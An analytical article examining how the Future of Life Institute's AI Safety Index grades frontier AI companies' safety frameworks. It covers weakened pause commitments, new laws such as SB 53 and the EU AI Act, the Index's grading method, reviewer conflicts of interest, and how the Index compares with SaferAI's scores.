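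In return, Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The policy provides for outside review in some circumstances, although Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require any. The company also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. The July panel graded version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence.

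In the July 2026 findings, a reviewer objected that OpenAI's updated framework left room to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute still lists the version of 15 April 2025, which the Winter 2025 panel had already given a C+, so the change is older than the findings might suggest. OpenAI still commits to halting development at its Critical threshold, so it has qualified its promise but not dropped it.

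One reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. The company had less to give up than Anthropic, because in 2024 it could already choose extra protocols instead of a pause. Its current framework dates from 17 April 2026.

Meta replaced its framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April 2026. Reviewers said Meta had also backslid on pausing, though the Future of Life Institute's summary of the domain does not quote the wording they objected to. Meta's highest risk tier is now broader in one respect, because it used to cover only models that could uniquely enable a catastrophe and now also includes cases where continued development could substantially contribute to one. This change would make the framework stricter only if Meta still had to stop when a model reached that tier.

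According to one reviewer, all the developers now accept that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This condition lets every company wait for another to go first. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to move first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

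Despite all this, Anthropic's framework grade rose to a B- in July 2026, the highest any company has received in this domain. It had been only 0.05 points short of that grade in Winter 2025, and reviewers liked the new version's detailed definitions and provisions for outside review. A single grade can't show when a framework becomes more informative but less binding.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, put the criticism more strongly in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, saying companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it no longer promises to stop if a more dangerous model needs protections the company cannot provide.

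### What the law now requires

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

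SB 53 therefore addresses part of the panel's criticism, although $1 million is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Developers still write most of the rules and can loosen them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. So California can punish a company for breaking a promise but has little control over how much the company promises.

Anthropic handles these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance document mainly covers models that Anthropic has deployed externally. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in the voluntary policy, so the attorney general would probably find them harder to enforce.

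The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is much larger than California's penalty. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had signed only the code's safety and security chapter, the one that covers frameworks, and advised Meta to sign the code.

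Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which reviewers had found missing at almost every company. The July 2026 panel welcomed these laws but warned that they would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously. Tegmark told Kulp that he would like something like "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires such approval for general-purpose models.

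Governments can also intervene without using a company's framework. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. FLI does not connect the order to any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

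## How far can the grades be trusted?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes most of what goes into the Index, including the grading sheets and the questions it sent to companies. Readers can check the evidence behind a grade, but they can't see how each reviewer turned that evidence into a letter grade.

### Disagreement behind the averages

Reviewers weight the indicators as they like, and FLI publishes only the average of their grades. A hypothetical company would score 2.0 if all six reviewers gave it a C, or if three gave it a B and three gave it a D. The first panel would agree that the framework is basic, while the second would be split between reviewers who see minor gaps and reviewers who think the document is weak. The company would learn much more from that split than from the average.

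Differences in weighting alone can cause such a split. If a framework deserves a B on three indicators and an F on governance, a reviewer who weights all four equally would give it 2.25, a C, while one who makes governance 70% of the grade would give it 0.9, a D-.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that letting reviewers choose their own weights allows them to emphasise what they consider most critical, and acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency between reviewers. The choice is reasonable, since nobody has established the right weights. Keeping individual grades secret is harder to defend, because although it may protect reviewers from pressure by the companies, FLI could publish the highest and lowest grades without naming anyone.

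Some averages still reveal disagreement among the graders, because few combinations of grades produce them. In Winter 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 0.55. If FLI took a plain average of standard letter grades, there must have been six or eight graders. Either way, at least three gave each company an F and at least one gave it a D or better. The graders had the same evidence, and neither company had a framework.

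Anthropic led OpenAI by only 0.10, so with six or eight graders, a single reviewer grading OpenAI one letter higher would have put it first. Closing the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would take five such changes with six graders, or seven with eight.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why xAI got an F in 2024, even though FLI's scale allowed a D for a framework that was still in development. xAI had told FLI that it was writing one. According to a footnote in the grading sheet, xAI had already set thresholds for restricting deployment, covering expert-level virology and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

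xAI's score was 0.35. The Future of Life Institute reports that at least four of the seven reviewers graded every domain, and within that range there is only one way to get 0.35: half the graders gave a D- and half gave an F. So half the panel apparently followed the scale, and the published F comes from rounding down the average. Meta and Zhipu AI had exactly the same score, which suggests that xAI gained nothing by describing its plans.

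FLI called the scale a "rough grading rubric" and noted that reviewers could assess only the three published frameworks. That explains the F grades, but they still don't match the scale, which reserved an F for companies with no plan or an ineffective framework. The mismatch had little practical effect, since a full D would have raised xAI's overall score by about 0.11.

### FLI's own views

FLI campaigns for binding regulation, chooses the reviewers and writes the sheets they read. It says it picked the Winter 2025 panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. In 2024, when Max Tegmark issued the invitations, it favoured academics and nonprofit leaders for the same reason.

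Reviewers may also have non-financial reasons to grade a company harshly or leniently. Seven of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers are academics, and the eighth, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. She has no obvious financial reason to mark a company down, but a poor grade supports her case for new laws, as it does FLI's. Other reviewers' ties could affect their grades in different ways. Yi Zeng, who graded three Chinese companies, sits on a Chinese national committee on AI governance. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a reviewer in 2024, had been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly, but it is another reason to publish the spread of grades.

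In Winter 2025, FLI also began recording whether companies had endorsed its own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could thus earn credit for agreeing with the organisation that runs the Index, and reviewers gave Z.ai credit because its leadership had endorsed the statement. The indicator is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain, so it had no direct effect on the framework grades. If domains and indicators were weighted equally, it would account for a sixtieth of the overall score.

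FLI has more influence on the framework grades through the sheets. In 2024, the sheets consisted largely of quotations from the three frameworks. The Winter 2025 sheets contain more of FLI's own assessments. For instance, FLI calls Anthropic's thresholds "primarily qualitative and not directly measurable", and the panel later asked Anthropic for quantitative thresholds. Reviewers could follow the links to the original documents, but busy reviewers might rely on the summary.

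FLI says it limited bias by applying the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company. The best check on the grades is that other people, working without FLI's panel, reach similar conclusions about vague thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and were, if anything, harsher. FLI's campaigning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low grades.

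### Documents and practice

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades safety frameworks as written documents. It says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Companies also control what they disclose, so FLI often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. FLI leaves out some important subjects, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish the data.

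A careful company with a short policy may get a worse grade than a careless one with a long policy. Stelling and colleagues, whose evaluation has the same weakness, give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework also contained capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August 2025, dropped them.

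FLI listed that final framework as progress, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had weakened several promises from its draft. In the draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, xAI said only that it "may" notify them, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing. The panel's decision not to raise xAI's score seems fairer than FLI's description of the framework as progress.

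This objection limits what the grades mean more than it counts against the grading. A good framework grade shows only that a company has made good promises. A poor one is still informative, because outsiders have no commitments to hold a company to if it won't say publicly what it would do with a dangerous model.

### Chinese companies

The domain rewards companies for publishing their own rules, which is more common in the United States than in China. FLI accepts that this makes it hard to compare companies fairly, and doesn't think it's obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own commitments or government standards and draft laws.

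For Winter 2025, it added a guide to the Chinese system, which sorts the rules by legal force:

- National laws and regulations are binding, and companies that break them can lose access to the market. They cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, and one binding standard requires labels on AI-generated content.
- Local regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen are also binding, but they don't apply to the three companies graded, which register their models in Beijing or Zhejiang.
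- Technical standards are voluntary, though many companies adopt them to pass government assessments.
- Drafts and policy guidance have no legal force but indicate what the government is likely to require later.

At the time, no binding national rule dealt explicitly with the extreme risks that safety frameworks cover. The closest equivalent was the voluntary standard on risk management, which asks organisations to assign responsibility for handling risks and to monitor the results. It lists weapons development and loss of control as sources of risk, but it does not require organisations to publish anything.

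The guide helped Chinese companies more in other domains, where reviewers praised compulsory watermarking and incident reporting. For safety frameworks, it could explain why a company hadn't published one, but reviewers still had no document to grade. Z.ai has the weakest excuse, because it promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so these two companies got F grades for lacking a document that neither Chinese law nor any pledge of their own required. Stelling and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only companies with a published framework.

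### Comparing one edition with another

Every company graded in both 2024 and Winter 2025 scored higher on frameworks in the later edition. The increases range from 0.53 points for Z.ai to 1.65 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FLI says stable indicators make it possible to follow companies over time. It kept 32 of the 34 indicators from Summer 2025 in the next edition, including all four for frameworks.

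That argument doesn't cover the change from 2024 to Summer 2025, when FLI replaced the framework indicators. By Winter 2025, the grading scale had changed too. A rise from 2024 to either later edition therefore combines real improvement with a change in what the grade measures. Much of the improvement for Meta and xAI must be real, because they had no published framework in 2024 and had one a year later. Anthropic already had a detailed framework in 2024, so much more of its rise could come from the new method.

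Even the two 2025 editions are hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic each gained about half a point for frameworks they had published before the Summer edition. Yet Anthropic's overall score rose by only 0.03, from the 2.64 that the Future of Life Institute reported in Summer 2025 to 2.67, so its average in the other five domains must have fallen slightly. Whatever raised the framework scores was therefore largely specific to that domain and not a result of more generous grading in general.

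DeepSeek is an even clearer case, because its framework score rose from 0 to 0.55 although the company still had no framework and hadn't answered FLI's survey.

FLI keeps adjusting the Index. Axios counted 37 indicators and seven reviewers in July 2026, compared with 35 and eight in Winter 2025. To separate improvement from changes in method, FLI could ask each new panel to regrade one old framework without revealing the earlier score.

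### What other evaluations found

Stelling and colleagues took almost the opposite approach to FLI's. They scored each company on 65 criteria, from 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, which count equally. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. For all 780 scores, the researchers published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

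The table gives their results next to the Index's framework scores. Both evaluations used the same version of Anthropic's policy, 2.2.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Index, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 2.55 |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | not graded |
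| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 1.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 2.45 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 1.50 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | not graded |
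| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | not graded |

The percentages look worse than the letter grades partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard, borrowed from older industries. But they calculated that a company could reach 51% by copying, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve companies had already adopted.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. A full definition would state both how bad an outcome is and how likely the company will allow it to be. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but doesn't specify whether it would accept a one in a hundred chance of it or only one in a million. Without that probability, nobody can check whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

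Five companies appear in both evaluations, and the two rankings put nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order. Both place Anthropic first, OpenAI a close second and xAI last. Only the order of Google DeepMind and Meta differs. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index but one point behind in the SaferAI study. One point means little, since the study's text and tables differ by up to four points in places. The larger disagreement is over the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is 13 percentage points in the study but only a tenth of a grade point in the Index.

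Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the research and model cards that other evaluations also consider. That applies to the Index's overall grades but is less convincing for its framework domain, which mainly covers the same documents. A better explanation is that the two evaluations use different criteria. The SaferAI researchers deduct points for discretionary wording such as "may", which Google DeepMind uses often. They also check whether a commitment exists without judging whether it is good. This helps Meta, which describes its thresholds and threat scenarios clearly, whereas FLI's reviewers could object that the thresholds were too high.

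The two methods gave very different results for Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision. FLI's panel welcomed its wider coverage, and the company's score rose sharply. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts and found several changes that lowered its marks. The old version defined one research threshold with an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the new one uses only the word "substantially". Google DeepMind also removed the names of three councils that oversaw the framework, and added a provision that lets it consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. The framework became both broader and looser, but the Index's single grade mostly reflected the broader coverage.

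The two evaluations aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Different people assigned the scores, but FLI organised its sheets around SaferAI's indicators, down to sub-headings such as "Setting a Risk Tolerance". Both sets of graders therefore looked for measurable thresholds, and both would tend to miss anything that SaferAI's scheme leaves out. The 2024 panel worked from different indicators, and one of its experts also asked for clearer thresholds, which provides a partial check.

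SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and G42 then came third in the ranking. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check the published reasons for each score. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. The researchers later narrowed the scope to frameworks because large companies publish more and could gain an unfair advantage. AI Lab Watch, a separate project by Zach Stein-Perlman, still uses the wider scope, and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall.

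The rubric by Alaga and colleagues can't confirm or contradict any of these rankings, because they graded only made-up examples. Their seven criteria come with 21 indicators to help graders apply them:

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, even if some of its assumptions were wrong.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether the staff responsible have enough authority.
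- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can understand the commitments and check them.

The rubric grades transparency and compliance separately, so a framework that is clear but unlikely to be followed would do well on the first and badly on the second, while the Index would blend the two. But the rubric shares some of the Index's weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart.

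"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric: a survey of outside experts, a Delphi study, and an audit. FLI's procedure most resembles the survey, which is the simplest. In a Delphi study, the experts would discuss their reasons in a workshop and could then change their grades, which might have revealed why FLI's reviewers disagreed about companies with no framework. The most demanding option is an audit by a third party with access to confidential documents and key staff. Only an audit could establish whether a company does what its framework promises, and it would need the company's cooperation.
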